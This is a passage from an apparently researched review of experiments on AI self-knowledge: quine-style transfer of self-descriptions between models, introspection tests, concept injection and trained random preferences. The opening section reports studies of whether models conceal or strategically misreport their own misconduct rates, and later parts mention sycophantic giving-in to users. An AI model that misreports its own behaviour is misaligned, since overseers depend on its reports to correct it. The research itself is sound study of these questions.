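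If a model were concealing accurate information about its own misconduct, the list experiment should have recovered some of it, unless the model also falsified its counts. On PropensityBench, the six smaller models also answered 0% for competitors' products, so their denials weren't purely self-protective. They gave graded answers only about AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 4 gave graded predictions about the same named models, so naming a model doesn't always lead to an answer of 0%.

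Gemini's fall from 75% to 0% suggests concealment more than any other result does, because the model gave a high figure until it learned how the test worked. It could also have understood the question differently, since choosing the option worth the most points sounds more like following the rules of an exam than knowingly choosing a wrong answer does.

Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their data can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. A model that sincerely repeats what it has read about AI assistants could give the same answers as a model that lies consistently. They suggest checking whether a simple program can read the true rates from the internal activity of a model with public weights as the model answers. If it could, and the model still answered 0, the model would have the information but not report it. That would rule out ignorance, but it wouldn't show whether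 the model was lying or had only learned to answer that way.

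## Whether a description lets another model reproduce the behaviour

Most self-descriptions are prose, and a formula can't score a sentence such as "I value honesty but stay open to correction" the way it can score the percentages that Blandfort and Pawar collected. Babu and colleagues therefore had one model, the author, describe itself, and gave the description to a second model, the receiver, as instructions. Both models then answered the same questions. If the description captures what is particular about the author, the receiver's answers should become more like the author's.

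A quine test checks whether a model's description of itself lets another model rebuild the first model's choices. *Quine Programs*, a teaching page from Loyola Marymount University, defines a quine as a program that outputs its own source code without just printing the file that contains it.

### Measuring fidelity

The test has 110 questions, each with two short options. One pair is "A memorable rounded figure for the headline" and "The exact awkward figure with its decimals intact". Other questions concern ethics, culture, AI governance, who deserves moral concern, how an assistant should act, and the model itself. Models reply with a single letter, so writing style can't affect the score. They answer each question four times, twice with the options in each order, because some models choose mostly by the order of the options. Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers excluded for this reason,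 changed its usual choice on 78% of trial questions when the options were swapped.

The author first answers the questions under the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The share of its answers going to each option is its reference profile. It then writes the self-description in a separate conversation. The receiver answers the questions once under the standard instruction and once with the description replacing that instruction.

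To compare two profiles, the researchers use a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how much a single answer would reveal about which of two models gave it. Suppose someone tosses a coin to pick one of the models and shows you its answer to one question. If both models choose each option equally often, the answer tells you nothing and the divergence is 0. If one model always picks the first option and the other always picks the second, the answer settles the matter and the divergence is 1. In general:

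divergence = H(average of *p* and *q*) − average of H(*p*) and H(*q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the rates at which the two models pick the first option. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. It ranges from 0 for a model that always gives the same answer to 1 for a model that picks each option half the time. Fidelity is one minus the average divergence over all the questions.

In an invented example, the author chooses the exact figure 75% of the time and the receiver chooses it 50% of the time. The average of the two rates is 62.5%, which has an entropy of 0.954. The entropies of the separate rates are 0.811 and 1, which average 0.906. The divergence is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies, or about 0.049. Fidelity is 1 minus the divergence, so it is 0.951 on this question.

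High fidelity scores are easy to reach, and they don't give the percentage of answers that match. A receiver that answered at random would score 0.69 against an author that always answered each question the same way. Two models that behaved identically on 98 questions and always gave opposite answers to the other 12 would score 0.89.

Four fidelity scores matter for each description, all measured against the author's reference profile. The table gives the averages for 500-word descriptions and the scores for one pair, in which DeepSeek-V3 is the author and GLM-4.5-Air is the receiver.

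| Score | Who answers | Instruction | Average | DeepSeek-V3 to GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B* | receiver | standard | 0.892 | 0.886 |
| F_cross | receiver | author's self-description | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| F_self | fresh copy of the author | author's self-description | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| *C* | fresh copy of the author | standard | 0.979 | 0.985 |

The gain from a description is F_cross − *B*. Subtracting *B* removes the credit for what the two models already have in common, much as subtracting the average person's profile did for the descriptions of Ruth. *C* is a practical ceiling, since even the same model run twice doesn't match itself perfectly.

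GLM scored 0.886 for similarity to DeepSeek with only the standard instruction and 0.831 after reading DeepSeek's self-description. The gain is therefore −0.055 (95% interval −0.099 to −0.015), so reading the description made GLM less like DeepSeek. A fresh copy of DeepSeek scored 0.098 higher than GLM after reading the same text, but it was already 0.099 ahead when both had only the standard instruction. The description lowered both scores by about the same amount, so the gap is not evidence that DeepSeek can use its own description better than GLM can.

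### No average gain

The researchers tested ten models from nine labs in 20 pairs, each with an author and a receiver. In half of the requests, they just asked the author to describe its values, preferences and ways of deciding. In the others, they added that another AI system would use the text to behave exactly as the author would. The table shows the average gain for both kinds of description, and for prose about ocean currents, physical processes and everyday scenes.

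| Length in words | Plain self-description | Self-description written for another system | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.014 | −0.025 | −0.010 |
| 500 | −0.018 | −0.017 | −0.010 |
| 2,000 | −0.013 | −0.014 | −0.010 |

None of the self-descriptions helped on average, and they did no better than the unrelated prose. For all six kinds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the average gain is below zero. Part of the small loss could come from how the researchers estimated the profiles, because for some models *B* was estimated from more answers than F_cross. Correcting for this left every average gain negative.

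With plain 500-word descriptions, 10 of the 20 pairs had a significant loss and one had a significant gain, of +0.065, when DeepSeek-V3 read Grok 4.3's description. Excluding one control that lists the test answers, Babu and colleagues found eight significant gains across all their experiments with models' ordinary preferences, and DeepSeek-V3 was the receiver in every one. These gains may therefore reflect how DeepSeek-V3 reacts to instructions more than how well the other models described themselves.

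Sharing a base model didn't help either. Hermes 3 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same pretraining but different post-training. Under the standard instruction, their fidelity to each other was 0.915, above the average for unrelated models. Reading each other's descriptions lowered it by 0.031 in one direction and 0.042 in the other.

### What the controls rule out

Transfer could fail for many reasons besides a poor description. The researchers ran the most controls on three models (DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok 4.3), which form six pairs with an average *B* of 0.863.

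| What the receiver read | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The author's choices on all 110 test questions | +0.097 |
| 500-word self-description | −0.004 |
| The same, reworded by another model | −0.007 |
| The same, with an order to answer as the entity described | −0.013 |
| The same, placed in the user's message | −0.005 |
| Description by a third model from 90 recorded choices | −0.124 |
| Description by the author from the same 90 choices | −0.116 |
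| Description by the author from about 55 more stable choices | −0.031 |
| A list of about 55 stable choices, with no description | −0.008 |

Receivers given the answer key (first row) reached a fidelity of 0.960 to the author, and 0.959 and 0.955 in two other groups of three models. Instructions can therefore change a receiver's choices almost as far as the test can measure. The author's own copies did no better with the key than other models. However, a receiver can follow an answer key by looking up each question, so this control doesn't show that receivers can turn general statements about values into choices.

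Receivers were told to answer as the entity described, which rules out the possibility that they ignored the descriptions for lack of such an instruction. The reworded version makes it unlikely that the particular phrasing caused the result.

If the author models don't know their own preferences, descriptions based on their actual choices should work better. To test this, the researchers gave either the author or a third model a list of the author's choices on 90 other questions and asked for a 500-word first-person description. Both versions did much worse than the ordinary self-description. Even copies of the author scored only about 0.78 with these texts, compared with 0.904 with the ordinary one.

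The 90 questions were a poor source for descriptions because the models' choices on them depended too much on the order of the options, which is why the researchers had dropped them from the test. On 30 of them, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen each option equally often, and the list recorded whichever option came first. The researchers then used half of the stable test questions to write new descriptions and the other half to test them. The loss shrank to 0.031, but there was still no gain. Who wrote the description also made no detectable difference. Copies of the model that wrote it scored 0.852 with that model's own description and 0.846 with another model's.

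Receivers' fidelity fell by 0.06 to 0.09 when they read lists of 30, 60 or 90 of the author's choices. These lists were flawed because each line put the chosen option first, and receivers picked up the pattern. With 30 examples, they chose the first option 63% of the time, up from about 50%. Randomising the order and using stable questions brought the average change in fidelity to −0.008, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.024.

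A receiver that had seen about half of the author's real choices was, on average, no better at reproducing the rest. The receivers may have missed a pattern that was there. But if these models differ mostly in unrelated quirks, a summary of the author's values would fail even if the author knew itself perfectly. The other failures would then be weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge.

Rewriting the descriptions doesn't seem to make them more effective. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each description five times, showing it where the receiver's choices differed from the author's on the 90 dropped questions. In five of the six pairs, no rewrite beat the original on those questions. In the sixth, one rewrite beat the original by 0.006, but in the real test that rewrite turned Grok's gain of 0.065 with DeepSeek-V3 into a loss of 0.104. The rewrites relied on unstable questions,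 so a better-informed search might still find a text that works.

### Descriptions of an assigned persona

To test whether receivers can act on general prose at all, the researchers gave models preferences that a short text could specify. They wrote three policies of about 150 words each, none of which mentions a test question. The "guardian" policy favours caution, human oversight and familiar things. The "pioneer" policy favours autonomy, discovery and worthwhile risks, and extends moral concern to animals and to AI systems with inner lives. The "ledger" policy favours whatever produces the most total welfare.

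DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok 4.3 each answered the questions under each policy, producing nine new profiles for receivers to reproduce. Each model also wrote a self-description while still under the policy. The other two models then read either the policy or the self-description and answered the questions, and the researchers compared their answers with the original model's.

GLM's fidelity to DeepSeek acting under the guardian policy was 0.708 with the standard instruction, 0.947 when GLM read the policy, and 0.945 when it read the self-description that DeepSeek wrote under the policy. Over all nine profiles, the average gain was +0.198 for the policy text (interval +0.148 to +0.248) and +0.185 for the self-description (+0.141 to +0.230). The researchers measured these gains on 57 of the 110 questions, after using the other 53 to check that the policies changed behaviour. On those 57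 questions, the models' ordinary self-descriptions gave the same receivers a gain of −0.010 (−0.040 to +0.019).

This control is more informative than the answer key because it shows that a model can read 500 words of prose another model wrote about itself, apply them to questions the text never mentions, and give answers much closer to that model's. The ordinary self-descriptions must therefore have failed for some reason other than an inability to apply such a text.

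Receivers started much closer to models' ordinary profiles than to the assigned personas, so they had less room to improve. This may explain some of the difference in gains, but probably not all of it. The personas started at an average of about 0.68. If the ceiling is again about 0.98, a gain of 0.185 covers around 60% of the distance. Ordinary profiles started at about 0.86, so covering the same proportion would have produced a gain of about 0.07, well above the interval's upper limit of 0.019.

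The writer's access to the policy may matter more. A model that had the guardian policy in its instructions could restate it, so the success of its self-description is evidence of good copying but only weak evidence of self-knowledge. Experiments that train a trait into a model avoid this problem because there is no text to copy. The personas were also designed to be simple. A few principles determine most of their answers, whereas a model's ordinary preferences may not follow from principles that fit in 500 words.

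Babu and colleagues don't claim to have separated these explanations. A useful next step would be to have an outside model describe the guardian from its choices alone. If that description also transferred well, the persona's simplicity would be the likelier explanation, because the outside model would never have seen the policy.

### Whose description is it?

The researchers also checked whether a receiver behaved more like an author model after reading that model's description than after reading a third model's. A gain in similarity alone wouldn't show that a description is specific, because a description of the typical assistant could make an unusual receiver more typical and so more like almost any author.

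It did, by an average of 0.006. The interval was +0.001 to +0.011 in the main analysis, which uses the same resampled questions for every comparison, and −0.003 to +0.014 in a looser one. The near-chance score mentioned earlier for identifying authors, 46 of 96, comes from checking which of the other two models in its group a receiver had moved further towards. The descriptions therefore contained at most a trace of usable information about who wrote them.

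The descriptions did change the receivers' choices. A 500-word description shifted the average choice rate by about 12 percentage points per question, compared with 9 for unrelated prose and 4 between two runs with the same standard instruction. The average gap between author and receiver was 16 points, so a 12-point shift could have closed most of it, but most of the movement was in other directions. Movement towards the author equalled 18% of the gap. Unrelated prose produced 11%, perhaps because almost any distraction makes extreme preferences more moderate. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the receiver's overall distance from the author grew.

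Each receiver also reacted similarly to descriptions by different authors. The shifts that two authors' descriptions caused in one receiver correlated at +0.53, compared with +0.29 between a description and unrelated prose. Generic descriptions would produce this pattern because they contain roughly the same instructions, but so would a receiver that reacts the same way to any first-person statement of values.

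When a fresh copy of a model read the model's own description, its answers moved away from the model's usual ones, and average fidelity fell from 0.979 under the standard instruction to 0.918. Another model's description lowered it almost as much, to 0.926, while unrelated prose of similar length left it at 0.943 to 0.954. Grok 4.3 changed most, falling to 0.843 with its own description but staying at 0.968 with the unrelated text about ocean currents. Among the models' own descriptions, the 100-word versions lowered fidelity least, to 0.935, so longer descriptions didn't help.

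Self-descriptions cause only slightly more disturbance than unrelated prose. At 500 words, the difference was clear for the text about ocean currents but not for the one about everyday scenes, where the interval included zero. Self-descriptions also contain rules and refusals, which the other two texts lack, so the difference may not come from the information about the model's identity.

### True descriptions that fail as instructions

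A description can be true and specific to its author but still fail the quine test because it is a poor instruction. In the invented example above, the author chooses the exact figure 75% of the time and the receiver 50%. The author writes "I usually prefer the exact figure", which is true of the author and would be false of the receiver. After reading this, the receiver chooses the exact figure every time. Its fidelity on that question falls from 0.951 to 0.862 because it has turned a tendency into a rule.

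Gemma 4 31B was an extreme case. The description it wrote for another system included an instruction to say that it has no preferences. A fresh copy that read the 500-word version gave a usable answer in only 163 of 440 attempts. The instruction may accurately reflect what Gemma says when asked about itself, but following it prevented the copy from making choices that Gemma otherwise makes.

Receivers may also react differently to the same true statement. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far each change shifted the answers of small open models. They used the shifts in one model to predict those in another. The median score was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that the persona has no effect. The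 effects carried over only in part, so a sentence that shifts the behaviour of the model that wrote it by the right amount could shift another model's too much or too little. They also found that rewording the prompts could weaken such predictions. They studied assigned personas, so their results only suggest what might happen with self-descriptions.

A fairer test of how informative a text is might ask the reader to predict the author's behaviour instead of adopting it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did this with explanations of single decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A model's own explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors about similar cases, depending on the model, and helped by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than other models' explanations did. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

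Explanations don't help predictors in every setting. *Would this change your answer?* studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests, and found that ordinary explanations helped none of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weaker predictors and misled stronger ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

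The distinction between predicting and adopting can account for only some of the failed self-descriptions. Telling a reader to answer exactly as the described entity would is already close to asking for a prediction, and it produced no gain. Together with the specificity of just 0.006, this suggests that the descriptions contained little usable information about the models that wrote them, as well as being poor instructions. Researchers could test this directly by asking readers to estimate how often the model chose each option, once from its self-description and once from a description of AI assistants in general. Babu and colleagues have published 198 descriptions that could be used for this.

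### Limits of the test

The results cover only preferences between two short options, in English and without any conversation. The test has no questions about how often a model gives in to users or breaks a policy. A model could describe accurately when it does either, even if it is bad at conveying its preferences.

The researchers began with 200 questions and kept those on which at least five of six screening models had the same majority choice in both option orders. This made the test repeatable but left out less settled preferences. The looser rule they had planned to use would have kept 144 questions. They also excluded models with unstable choices, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results apply most directly to models that answer this kind of question consistently.

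The profiles were similar from the start, with an average distance of only 0.087 between *B* and *C*. In the group containing GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, even the answer key raised fidelity by just 0.046. Small improvements could therefore be hard to detect, particularly since each choice rate usually rests on four answers. The upper bounds do rule out an average gain of 0.01, about a ninth of the distance between *B* and *C*, for every kind of self-description used as a system instruction. But these bounds apply only to the models and texts tested, not to what other models might write.

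The researchers registered 30 predictions about the controls and replications before running them, and 29 held. The 30 did not include a prediction that ordinary self-descriptions would produce no gain, although that result appeared in every group of models.

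## Specific self-knowledge and privileged access

A model could pass every specificity test described so far without privileged access to itself, because the tests measure which systems a description fits, and privileged access depends on how the model got the information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example of privileged access, since people know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. A colleague who notices that someone skipped lunch may also conclude that the person is hungry. That conclusion would be just as accurate and specific to the person, but the colleague would have reached it by observing behaviour rather than through privileged access.

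### Names and published results

A model's name is about as specific as a self-description can be. But a model can give its name without examining anything inside itself, because its developer can train it on conversations in which a user asks who made it.

Models' mistakes about their own names suggest that they repeat names from their training. In a sweep of 190 models, each answered eight short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, five times each, with no instructions that might reveal the answer. About 60% of the models gave a name other than their official one at least once. The median model got its name wrong in at most three of its 320 answers (less than 1%), but a few models were wrong so often that the overall rate was about 8%.

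Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude, whose conversations are probably common in other models' training data. When three versions of Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. The errors also depended on the language. Qwen2.5 models often misnamed themselves in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so only in Chinese. A model has the same weights whatever language the user writes in, so a model that could read its identity from them should be able to do so in Korean too. *Some models don't identify with their official name* quotes DeepSeek V3's written reasoning, "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly", where the model assumes the name instead of working it out.

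A model can also know its own name without being able to recognize its own writing. When Bai and colleagues asked ten models which of the ten had written various texts, only four ever named themselves.

A model could also make its self-description specific by looking up its own rates in published test results and repeating them. Any other model with a search tool could give the same description, so a test of privileged access has to compare the model with an outsider that has the same information. Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison with the test records described earlier, and models gained nothing from reading their own record instead of another model's.

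### Predicting oneself against a trained outsider

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced what has become the standard test of introspection. A model counts as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model that has the first model's training data does not. "I am GPT-4o" probably fails this test because the name is likely to be in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could pass, but it could also fail if the training data included many corrections of the model's answers, because another model could draw the same conclusion from them.

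The researchers asked models about their behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, a model had to give the second character of the response it would write if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Asking for a property of the response stops the model from just completing the sentence. Models also had to predict whether their response would be an odd or even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers ran the original prompt separately to see what each model did.

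Before any special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of task not included in this training. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, so that both had been trained on the same evidence about it.

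| Model being predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy when the other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Testing in both directions, as in the crossed matrix described earlier, means the advantage can't come from one model being a better predictor or easier to predict. But the other models in the matrix were describing themselves and had never studied the model they were compared with.

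More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

Llama also got better at predicting how likely its answers were, although its training examples contained only the most likely answer, without its probability. For example, if a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second character of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. On one task of this kind, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. The model trained to predict Llama had an error of 21.3.

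In another experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, the researchers changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had been relying on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

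Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally working out the beginning of a response and then reading off the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the response was long. They couldn't predict how long a response would be, whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would name the main character of a story.

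The advantage also disappeared for sycophancy. After training, Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would switch its answer when asked "Are you sure?", against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting Llama's behaviour. Both models had learned something specific about Llama, but Llama had no privileged access to it. *Would this change your answer?* found no self-advantage in its own version of the test, but notes that a later study found one when models predicted how hints would affect their answers.

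### How similar the outsider is

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and were trained differently. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise the objection mentioned earlier, that a model may predict itself best only because no other model resembles it as closely. If a very similar model could predict Llama almost as well as Llama could, similarity could explain Llama's success. The outside model used for comparison should therefore be as similar as possible to the model being tested.

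Suppose model A's answers correlate at 0.10 with the behaviour of a model quite unlike it, 0.18 with that of a closer relative, and 0.24 with that of a near twin. If the three models' similarity to A is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation rises by 0.02 for each 0.1 of similarity. It should reach 0.26 at a similarity of 1, which is A itself. If A's answers do correlate at 0.26 with its own behaviour, A predicts itself better than it predicts any other model, but only by as much as similarity would lead one to expect. A correlation of 0.40 would leave 0.14 unexplained and would be evidence of privileged access. (All these figures are invented.)

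Song and colleagues looked for this extra amount in 21 openly available models, including pairs that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. None of the models had special training in self-prediction. In the grammar experiment, the researchers used pairs of sentences that were nearly identical except that one was ungrammatical. They measured each model's preference directly by calculating how likely it was to produce each sentence:

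direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence in each pair was better English, using eight wordings and both orders, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should fit those probabilities better than they fit a very similar model's. So that such a difference could appear, they used only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest.

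The models judged grammar well by both methods, so they had understood the question. But their answers correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of its near twin, the same model before or after post-training, or other models in its family. The correlation was significantly lower only with the probabilities of unrelated models, and the difference was 0.03. After the researchers controlled for how similar the models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than those of unrelated models.

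In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text. They used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The nonsense and random sequences have no correct continuation for the models to agree on, so each model's own preferences are more likely to show. The researchers again found no advantage for a model's answers about itself.

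These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training. Training might create an ability that models don't otherwise have. The correlations were also weak, so a self-advantage would have been hard to detect. But the objection still applies to the trained models, because Binder and colleagues didn't control for similarity. A model very similar to Llama and trained on Llama's behaviour might have predicted it much better than GPT-4o did.

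The experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour comes closest to using a twin, since the old and new versions were nearly the same model. However, the researchers scored it only on prompts where the two versions behaved differently, so the old version was a poor match on those prompts. The positive result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has a similar weakness, because the paper compared a model's explanations of its own behaviour with explanations by models from different families, which are the outsiders least similar to it.

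### Temperature and a stricter definition

Researchers also disagree about whether inferring something from one's own output counts as introspection. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that after writing a sentence, a model could correctly judge its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choice is. They considered this introspection because the temperature caused the report through its effect on the sentence.

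Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She can correctly report that she has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else in the room could make the same report by reading the thermometer.

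To see what the models were relying on, the researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence. Each model then said whether its temperature was high or low. The models almost always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were apparently basing their answers on the requested style.

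The researchers then compared three ways of judging the temperature used to generate a sentence. The judge was either the model that wrote the sentence, reflecting on it immediately, the same model in a separate conversation, or a different model. Reflection was no more accurate than a different model's judgment, and neither was better than chance. The tie alone is weak evidence against privileged access, because methods that perform at chance will always tie. But a model with privileged access to its temperature should have done better than chance.

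Temperature may be unusually hard to introspect on. Software normally applies it to the model's word probabilities after the model has calculated them. The model can then detect the setting only from the words already chosen, which an outsider can also see.

Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which an AI introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because someone with a copy of the model could, in principle, measure anything inside it. A model would meet the definition if it could report a state that others could find only with much more computation.

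Binder and colleagues' result may not meet it. Anyone who can use Llama can find the second character of its response by giving it the prompt. This takes about as much effort as asking Llama for a prediction and is far more reliable, since Llama's predictions are right 48.5% of the time. Llama can predict its responses better than an outsider that can only study past examples, but it has no advantage over one that can run Llama.

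### Injected concepts

The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from experiments that change a model's internal state without changing the text it reads. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, describes one such technique, called concept injection. As a model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey found the pattern for a concept such as "dust" by recording the activations when the model was asked to talk about dust, then subtracting the average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations in a new conversation.

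The prompt in that conversation told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept. The report had to come first because the model might otherwise have inferred the injection from its own words about dust, as an outsider could.

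Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected thoughts at the most effective strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. When he injected nothing, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, so a habit of claiming to have injected thoughts can't explain Opus 4.1's successes.

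The injection might instead have made the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model would normally answer "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The injection might also have made the model claim to detect an injected thought just to mention the concept. Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was 18% over 50 trials, almost the same as before.

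Other experiments suggest that the ability is fragile. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining that an injection was possible, 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that openly available models could also detect injections, but that their accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. Including a document about introspection lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but helped a Qwen model.

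A model's self-report could also be accurate about the presence of an injected thought but not about its content. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on open models with more controls and found some evidence of detection that the controls didn't explain. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes those models as detecting that something was wrong but often making up what it was.

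### Which findings meet which condition

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reviews this research using two conditions for introspection. The model must have privileged access, meaning its report depends on its internal states in a way the input alone can't explain. The report must also come from second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own processing, such as "I was guessing". Using internal states isn't enough, because every calculation a model makes uses them. A model that classifies a film review as positive relies on its activations, but nobody would call that introspection.

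The table shows how the main findings compare with these conditions.

| Finding | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models predict themselves better than trained outsiders do (Binder and colleagues) | Yes, compared with those outsiders | Not shown, because self-simulation could explain it |
| Models judge the temperature behind their own sentences (Song and colleagues) | Not shown | Not shown |
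| Models learn to predict labels based on their own activations | Not shown | Not shown |
| Models detect injected concepts (*Emergent Introspective Awareness*) | Yes, by design | Not shown |

In the experiments in the third row, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label more. Success looked like evidence that the model could read its own activations, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well or better using only representations of the individual words, before the model had processed them together. They also found that when the labels were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

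A study of conflicting beliefs had the same problem. It asked Llama 3 70B to predict which of three groups its own internal processing fell into after it read a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France. On one version of the task, Llama was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the two names, here "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is the same whether or not a researcher injects anything. Singh and colleagues question what the model detects, because in Lindsey's experiment "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is happening" were true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

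Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected injections in the original version of the task and rarely reported one when nothing unusual had happened, but they also often classified the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added an option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Lindsey's result largely held for Gemma 3 27B, but it also failed when it had three options. These models may therefore have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever the cause.

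The researchers couldn't test the Claude models, which might be able to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. But Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score wouldn't establish second-order computation. A simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on an internal state, but they wouldn't involve introspection. To rule out such a mechanism, researchers would have to study how the model produces the report. Lindsey also acknowledges that his evidence for this kind of self-representation is indirect.

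Singh and colleagues set a high standard for introspection and note that some philosophers would accept a less demanding account. Their objection to concept injection also does not count against privileged access, because even a general sense that something is wrong is information that an outsider reading the same text would lack.

### Momentary states and lasting tendencies

An injected concept is present in the model's activations while it answers the question, but a tendency to give in to users is a pattern across many conversations. If a model gives in during 40% of disputes about law, none of those disputes is taking place when someone asks about the rate, so introspection might not reveal the rate.

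A model could still report the rate if training had left it with a stored summary of its own behaviour. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility for models that accurately report arbitrary preferences they acquired in training. Such a report could be accurate and specific even if the model retrieved a fact about itself without examining how it makes decisions.

The model could also simulate what it would do, as Binder and colleagues suggest. This may work for the first word of a short response. But to estimate how often it would give in, the model would have to simulate many conversations and combine the results, and the trained models couldn't even predict the length of a single response. Simulation also needs a specific situation to start from, which may be one reason Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their behaviour better when they could see the exact test items.

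Lindsey prefers to call Binder and colleagues' result "self-modeling" and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. He accepts that a model predicts its own behavior better than other models can, and attributes this to its privileged access to the concepts it has learned. But he doesn't think this advantage shows that a model is aware of its own processing.

Success at one of these tasks is therefore little evidence of success at the other. A model that detects an injected thought about dust may be unable to report how often it abandons correct answers. Another model could fail every injection trial and still report that fault to a deployer, because it has an accurate stored summary of its behaviour.

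## Testing self-description on traits that cannot be guessed

A generic answer can pass for self-knowledge only when most assistants share the behaviour. Researchers can prevent this by training an arbitrary trait into a model and asking the model to describe it. If a coin toss decides whether the model will prefer high or low ceilings, a description of the typical assistant will be right half the time. A flattering description will do no better, because neither preference is more admirable. The training examples must show the trait without naming it. Otherwise the model could repeat a statement from its training data, as it can when it gives its own name.

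### Random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave random preferences to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They set up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo. His two options always differed on the same five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. A decision-maker always takes the option with the higher score:

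score = sum of (weight × value) over the five attributes

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and +40 for ceiling height, and the two condos are equal in every other way. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A has 0.9 for floor area and 0.8 for ceiling height, while condo B has 0.2 and 0.3. Condo A scores −72 + 32 = −40 and condo B scores −16 + 12 = −4, so Macbeth takes the small condo with low ceilings. (These numbers are invented.)

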